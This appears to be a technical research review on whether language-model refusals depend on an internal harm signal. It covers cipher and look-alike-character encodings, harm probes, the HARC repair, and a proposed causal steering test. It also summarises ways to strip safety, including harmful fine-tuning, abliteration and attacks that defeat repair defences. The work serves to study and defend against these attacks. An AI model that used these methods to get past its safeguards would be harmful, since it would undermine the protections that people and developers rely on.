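A repair can't make a model refuse a harmful request that it can't read. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) showed this with probes for biological harm in Llama 3.1 8B, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained the probes on plain conversations, then tested them on text in five ciphers that substitute, reorder or number the letters. The probes' AUC was only 0.57 to 0.67, depending on the probe and cipher.

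They then taught the model each cipher by fine-tuning it on encoded conversations and worked examples of encoding and decoding. This training restored nearly all of the detection. The same probes, without refitting, reached 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.999 for the main probe on plain text.

The scores before teaching may reflect the length of the requests rather than any trace of harm. The Northeastern researchers found that length alone separates harmful from harmless requests in JailbreakBench with an AUC of 0.654, and most ciphers preserve differences in length.

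The scores after teaching may also overstate how well the probe detects harm. On plain text, He and colleagues also report a stricter version of the AUC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. Their main probe scored 96% on this measure when the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68% when all the conversations, harmful and harmless, were about biology. The plain-text score of 0.999 suggests that the cipher tests used ordinary chats, so the probe may have partly detected the topic rather than harm.

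These experiments measured detection, not refusal. He et al. treat this kind of fine-tuning as a way to get around a model's safeguards, since a model can learn a cipher without learning to refuse in it. Teaching a cipher could give the model a usable harm signal but also let it answer requests it previously couldn't read. Anyone using this as a repair would also need to train the model to refuse in the cipher.

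Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five commercial models from 2024 to decode enciphered harmless texts and harmful instructions. The models could decode only ciphers common in training data. With one of these ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts exactly but only 64% of the harmful ones.

Maskey and colleagues interpret such differences between harmless and harmful texts as refusals. This is plausible here because a looser measure, overlap with the original text, fell just as far. In a second cipher, exact matches fell from 90% for harmless texts to 58% for harmful ones, but overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so many of those failures were probably small decoding errors. GPT-4o showed little difference overall, decoding 48% of harmless texts and 42% of harmful ones exactly. At least one commercial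 model thus seems to react to harm in a cipher it can read. But refusing to decode a text is not the same as refusing to help with a harmful task, and the harmless texts covered different topics, which may explain some of the difference.

A model that can read an encoding may still lose the harm signal. When the Northeastern researchers fitted a harm direction to plain requests and tested it on encoded requests left out of the fitting, the AUC was between 0.618 and 0.811, below each model's result on plain text and, at the low end, no better than using request length alone. They withdrew an earlier result in which the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. That test used encoded versions of the same requests they had fitted the direction to, so it could have recognised individual requests without detecting harm.

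That drop suggests a weakened harm signal, but the researchers don't claim this because 100 requests of each kind are too few to settle it. He and colleagues got a much better result with a larger training set, probably easier harmless examples, and a model trained at length on the cipher. The two results don't show how much of the harm signal remains when a model can read an encoding without special training.

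### Post-training and look-alike characters

The best evidence on refusal under an encoding comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released the model after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This post-training was not aimed at encodings, but it shows how far general safety training carries over to encoded requests. The Northeastern researchers ran their plain-text and look-alike tests on each version. The table shows each version's refusal rates and harm gaps, with $d'$ calculated from the rates.

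| Stage | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | $d'$ | Look-alike: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% / 45% | 55 | 2.70 | 99% / 79% | 20 | 1.37 |
| DPO | 96% / 17% | 79 | 2.64 | 90% / 61% | 29 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96% / 16% | 80 | 2.68 | 94% / 48% | 46 | 1.57 |

The encoded gap rose by 26 points over the post-training pipeline (95% confidence interval 14 to 38), so safety training on other requests does carry over to this encoding. However, the plain gap rose by 25 points, so the encoded gap was still 34 points smaller than the plain gap, compared with 35 points before. The Northeastern researchers conclude that post-training improves both forms by about the same amount and never eliminates the difference between them.

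Calling the shortfall "unchanged" is a little strong. If the four gaps are treated as independent, the change in the shortfall has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so the true shortfall could have narrowed or widened considerably. The encoded gap also grew from 36% to 58% of the plain gap, which looks more like catching up.

The $d'$ values, which measure how well the model tells harmful from harmless requests, are less encouraging. They hardly changed in plain text and rose only from 1.37 to 1.57 under the encoding. Post-training mostly changed how readily the model refuses. Tülu 3's training data includes harmless requests meant to reduce over-refusal, and the improvement in both gaps comes entirely from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The $d'$ values are imprecise because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, but they give little reason to think that post-training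 strengthened the harm signal.

The gap rose by 30 and 36 points with two other encodings, but those results are unreliable because the models often just repeated the encoded text. Four of the six combinations of stage and encoding failed the check for this repetition.

When testing a repair, it is easy to repeat one of the researchers' early mistakes. They saw refusals of encoded harmless requests falling and concluded that post-training was undoing the effect of the encoding. They had not yet measured plain text at each stage, and when they did, they found that the model was refusing fewer harmless requests in general.

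No comparable tests seem to exist for HARC, probe training or activation consistency training on encoded requests.

### Other languages

Detection carries over to other languages better than to unfamiliar ciphers, presumably because models can already read many languages. A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English conversations had an AUC of 0.999 on English and 0.997 on other languages. Training on the same number of examples drawn from all the languages gave 0.997 to 0.998 on the non-English conversations. These non-English figures pool all the languages, so detection could be much poorer in those with little training data.

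The Sarvam-30B steering test remains the best evidence on refusal because it used closely matched harmless requests in the same languages. Canesse and colleagues included French and Spanish translations among their harmful variants, but both languages have plenty of training data. HARC appears to have been tested only in English.

### Repairs that include disguised requests

Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when extracting the harm and refusal directions, but they have not tested this. Simply pooling disguised and plain requests may achieve little, because the disguised ones have a weaker signal.

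Suppose the difference between the harmful and harmless means is (3, 4) for plain requests and (0.4, −0.3) for requests disguised as code. Averaging the two gives a pooled direction of (1.7, 1.85), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the plain difference but only 0.10 with the code difference, so it would still miss harm in code. Extracting a separate direction for each disguise, from harmful and harmless requests in that disguise, avoids this problem.

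The closest evidence comes from methods that train on disguised requests without fitting a harm direction to them. After Shah and colleagues trained on reworded requests, far fewer attacks of the same kind succeeded. Karne's text classifier also became much better at catching indirect requests after training on indirect examples.

Training on one kind of disguise may not help with another, however. For their comparison, Chua and colleagues retrained Circuit Breakers on adversarial harmful requests from WildJailbreak, but the code scores, 0.277 in Llama and 0.392 in Qwen, were not far below those of the original models.

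A useful test would train on some disguises and hold out others. The attacks in *AdaSteer* (2025), which introduced the steering method of that name, cover a suitable range: persona framing, ciphers, low-resource languages, and harmful requests rewritten as tasks such as editing code or tables. The test would also need harmless requests in each form, including the forms held out of training.

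## Testing that refusal depends on the harm signal, and keeps doing so

Only a test that changes the harm signal inside a repaired model can show whether its refusals depend on that signal. The tester also needs to know how long any dependence lasts under further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

### Why a higher cosine is weak evidence

HARC training raises the cosine between the harm and refusal directions, most around layer 27 in Llama 3.1 8B. Chua and colleagues take this as evidence of coupling, but the loss makes such a rise likely even if refusal does not depend on the harm signal. The loss pushes harmful requests along the harm direction at the last instruction token and along the refusal direction at the last template token. The same LoRA matrices process both tokens, so one easy way to lower the loss is to push harmful requests along both directions at both tokens.

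Suppose the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is (1, 0) at the instruction token and (0, 1) at the template token. If training adds (1, 1) to harmful requests at both tokens, the differences become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The model could still be computing each shift from the words of the request, independently of the other shift.

The choice of data can also raise the cosine, because both directions come from the same two sets of requests. Any other difference between the sets, such as topic or phrasing, can contribute to both directions. A tester could reduce this overlap by fitting the refusal direction on harmful requests alone, comparing those the model refuses with those it answers. Even then, the cosine would measure only the angle between the directions, not whether refusal depends on the harm signal.

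### A causal test

1. Collect matched harmful and harmless requests that the repair never used, in plain text and in each disguise. Use half to fit directions and keep the other half for the test.

2. Fit a harm direction at the last instruction token, separately for the original model, the repaired model and each disguise. Also try the original model's direction in the repaired model. If only the new direction affects refusal, training has moved the signal.

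3. Choose a layer where adding the direction affects refusal in the original model. HARC trains late layers, where a change in the harm signal may come too late to have any effect.

4. Add the direction to harmless requests at several strengths, but only at the tokens of the user's text, so that later processing has to turn it into a refusal. Use vectors of the same length in both models. HARC pushes harmful readings up, so a strength based on each model's own gap between harmful and harmless requests could be larger after the repair.

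5. Lower the harm reading of harmful requests to the harmless average $m$. With $v$ as the harm direction, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v - m)\,v$$

6. Repeat both interventions with at least 20 random directions, moving the activations the same distance. Random directions often do very little, so add a harder control, such as the difference between harmless requests on two unrelated topics.

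7. Have a judge read the full replies. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a code model fine-tuned on harmful data gave 32 harmful requests an initial refusal probability above 0.9, but went on to write harmful content for 22 of them.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each of three models refuses as the tester adds more of the harm direction. The slope is the average rise per step in the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, where $r$ is the refusal rate.

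| Model | No change | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Slope, harm direction | Slope, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Repaired | 3% | 14% | 47% | 83% | 1.69 | 0.24 |
| Only readier to refuse | 10% | 23% | 43% | 67% | 0.97 | 0.24 |

With the effect of random directions subtracted, the slope is 0.73 in the original model and 1.45 in the repaired one, so the same increase in the harm signal has about twice the effect on refusal after the repair.

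Percentages can mislead about how strongly a model responds to harm. The model that is only readier to refuse has the same slope in log-odds as the original, but its refusal rate rises by 57 points over the three steps, compared with 25 for the original. This is because it starts nearer 50%, where the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in the rate.

Now suppose the tester lowers the harm reading on harmful requests. Refusals fall from 95% to 80% in the original model, from 99% to 70% in the repaired model, and from 99% to 96% in the model that is only more likely to refuse. The falls in log-odds are about 1.6, 3.7 and 1.4. Random directions barely change any of the rates. The repaired model again depends more on the harm signal than the other two, though log-odds are imprecise near 99%, because a test of 100 or 200 requests would include only one or two that were answered.

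Real results may be less tidy, and the two interventions can disagree.

| Adding harm to harmless requests | Removing harm from harmful requests | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope than before | Larger fall in refusal | Refusal depends more on the harm signal |
| Same slope | Same fall | The repair raised refusal in some other way |
| Steeper slope | Little or no fall | Harm can trigger refusal, but the model has other grounds for refusing, or the direction misses part of the signal |
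| Same slope | Larger fall | Refusal needs harm together with another cue that harmless requests lack |
| Random directions work as well | Random directions work as well | The intervention disrupts the model in general |
| Steeper slope in plain text only | Larger fall in plain text only | The dependence doesn't extend to the disguise |

A steeper slope can also bring more over-refusal, so the causal test supplements the harm gap and can't replace it.

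### Following the signal from attention to the MLPs

The test above shows whether harm affects refusal, but not by what route. The experiment in which Weng and colleagues copied attention updates between matched requests, then restored later MLP updates, could also trace the route in a repaired model. It compares the refusal evidence $S$ in three runs of a harmless request: unchanged, with the copied attention updates, and with the copied updates but some later MLPs reset. The total shift $T$ and the part that resetting removes, $B$, are

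$$T = S_{\text{copied}} - S_{\text{original}}, \qquad B = S_{\text{copied}} - S_{\text{reset}}$$

As a hypothetical example, if the refusal evidence is −3 in the first run, 1 in the second and −2 in the third, then $T$ is 4 and $B$ is 3, so 75% of the shift disappears.

Weng and colleagues did this with 100 matched pairs in both directions, so they also copied attention updates from harmless requests into harmful ones. As a control, they reset an equal number of randomly chosen later MLPs. The table shows how much of the shift disappeared.

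| Model | Attention updates copied | Selected MLPs reset | Random later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful into harmless | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful into harmless | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless into harmful | 69.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmful into harmless | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless into harmful | 86.6% | 84.4% |

The random sets also removed much of the shift, especially in Gemma, so many MLPs seem to contribute to it. Without this control, the 86.6% in Gemma would have looked like strong evidence that the selected MLPs were specifically responsible. Weng and colleagues drew only one random set for each model, so it is hard to tell how much more the selected layers contribute than others.

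Gemma's actual replies sometimes changed in line with the refusal evidence. It normally complied with 4 of 100 harmful requests, but with 22 when attention updates from harmless requests were copied in, and with 5 once the MLPs were restored to their original values. In reasoning mode, however, copying updates from harmful requests into harmless ones raised refusals only from 8 to 9. The intervention acts on only one token, just before the answer, and the written reasoning may already have determined the reply by then.

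To judge a repair, a tester would run the experiment on the original and repaired models with the same pairs and layers. A larger $T$ after the repair would mean that the same swap moves refusal further, and $B/T$ would be the share of the effect that passes through the chosen MLPs. Weng and colleagues divide each model's shifts by its normal difference in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless requests. A before-and-after comparison should use one divisor for both models, because otherwise a repair that doubled both the shift and the normal difference would appear to have done nothing.

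The experiment also can't yet test whether refusal depends on harm, because copying a whole attention update transfers everything that differs between the two requests, including their topic and wording. Copying only the component along the harm direction, with a random vector of the same length as a control, would isolate the harm signal much better.

### Whether anyone has tested a repaired model this way

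None of the researchers who trained the repairs discussed here appear to have published such a test. Chua and colleagues measured cosines and readings in the HARC models. The ETH and Tübingen researchers deleted refusal directions from their probe-trained models but do not report adding or removing a harm direction.

Shah and colleagues came closest when they steered with the average change their training made to the activations, but that change could include the refusal signal itself.

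It is therefore still a hypothesis that any of these repairs makes refusal depend on recognising harm. Testing it should take little work, since the probe-trained checkpoints and HARC's adapters are public.

### Fine-tuning and abliteration

Chua and colleagues tested HARC's durability by fine-tuning the repaired Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests paired with harmful replies. They measured attack success on JailbreakBench every 20 steps. About 160 harmful examples returned the model to baseline behaviour. Circuit Breakers gave partial resistance up to about 400 examples. RepBend's attack success rate stayed at zero, but the RepBend model had already been refusing most requests of any kind.

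They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes the model along only a few directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model they fine-tuned on refusals in the ordinary way lost its refusals about as quickly. Refusal is also fragile in ordinary chat models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, training on 100 harmful examples cut refusals in six of them from at least 91% to at most 6%. The training settings differ, but nothing suggests that HARC makes refusal more durable.

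Probe-trained models seem to resist abliteration much better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* applied an automatic abliteration tool to its trained models and scored their replies to 40 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. Each cell gives the score before and after abliteration.

| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
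|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.36 |

The same tool raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, so the models trained with updated probes resisted it far better. But the tool tries 200 settings and keeps the one that produces the fewest refusals without changing the model too much. The models trained with updated probes hardly ever refuse openly, so the search had almost nothing to reduce. The result is weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who targets the way they sidestep requests.

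Further fine-tuning had a very different effect. The researchers trained the Llama models on 400 conversations, varying the share that were harmful, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They scored the results with a slightly newer judge.

| Model | Before | No harmful data | 20% harmful | 60% harmful | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
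| 16 updated probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 16 retrained probes | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model trained against 16 updated probes stayed somewhat safer than the ordinary Llama. But fine-tuning on harmless data alone undoes probe training, so a company could remove the repair by accident while adapting the model to answer customers' questions. A durability test should therefore include fine-tuning on harmless data, even if the model has passed an abliteration test.

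### Where the damage moves

Protecting the layers where refusal seems to fail is an obvious defence against fine-tuning. Researchers at Korea University, Yonsei University and Zoom tried it on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*.

The harm signal survived training on 100 harmful examples. A probe fitted on each original model still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the damaged version, with an AUC between 0.750 and 0.995. But all the scores had shifted, and at its old threshold the probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. An operator who relies on a harm probe should therefore recalibrate it after any fine-tuning.

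To locate the damage, they replaced a damaged model's activations at one layer with those of the original model, at every step of the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal returned once they did this at about layer 15 to 17 of 32. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning, but the model still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and the layer at which refusal could be restored had moved up to 27 or 28. Freezing also failed in the other five models with 100 examples.

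Freezing worked better when the training data contained few harmful examples. With 5% harmful examples, the frozen Llama still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but with 15% it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can use more.

Freezing the layers that a repair such as HARC trains would probably not be enough to protect it, because later fine-tuning could disrupt refusal in other layers. For the same reason, a tester who repeats the causal test after fine-tuning should search all the layers again.

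### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do more, because it controls the training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* adds eight trusted safety examples to the training. It keeps the model's first-word probabilities on these examples close to the original model's, and it trains the model on each whole refusal so that the reply doesn't turn harmful after a safe opening.

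The authors first fine-tuned three code-writing models on 300 harmful examples without this defence. Attack success on harmful cybersecurity requests reached 97% to 98%, yet newly fitted probes still detected harm in the late layers with an AUC above 0.97. A general set of harmful instructions weakened one model's refusal of malicious code requests the most, more than either of two sets about code. Screening a customer's data for dangerous code would therefore miss some of the risk.

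The defence lowered attack success by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning, and the models refused only 2.7% of XSTest's harmless questions. It beat five other defences by 24 to 71 points. These gains depend on the company running the defence. A company using it to protect a repaired model would need to repeat the causal test, because the method preserves refusals whether or not they depend on the harm signal.

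### Attackers who know the repair

Chua and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test HARC against attackers who know which signals it trains and design their attacks accordingly. Low scores for existing attacks are weak evidence that HARC would resist such attackers, because those attacks were designed for models without HARC.

This knowledge can matter a great deal for other defences. The researchers who froze layers also tried to repair damaged models by removing the two largest components of the weight change. This restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models after a short attack. In Llama, ordinary changes such as training for longer reduced the recovery from 99% of the original refusal rate to as little as 35%. An attacker who knew about the repair reduced the recovery to zero.

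A second repair filtered the weight change using a comparison of safety-trained and untrained models. It worked better against ordinary attacks than a control that shrank the weight change by the same amount, but no better than the control against informed attackers.

HARC's intended design leaves it unclear whether an informed attacker would have to suppress both the harm and refusal directions or only one. Chua and colleagues write that activity along either direction should trigger refusal, so an attacker would have to suppress both. But they also write that suppressing one direction must suppress the other, so suppressing one would be enough.

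Removing the harm signal from harmful requests would help to distinguish these cases. If the model still refuses, it has another basis for refusing. If refusal collapses, it depends on the harm signal alone. That collapse would be the best evidence of a repaired link, but it would also reveal the link's main weakness, and a developer may want some refusals that don't depend on one signal.

A fair test would give an independent team the repaired model, a full description of the method and a fixed amount of computing to attack it. The team should use the same amount to attack the original model, to separate the effect of the repair from the effect of a better attack. They should also record the harm signal for every harmful request the model complies with. Low signals would suggest that the attacks now work by hiding the harm, so the model needs to recognise it better. High signals would mean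 that the model can still be made to comply with requests it recognises as harmful.
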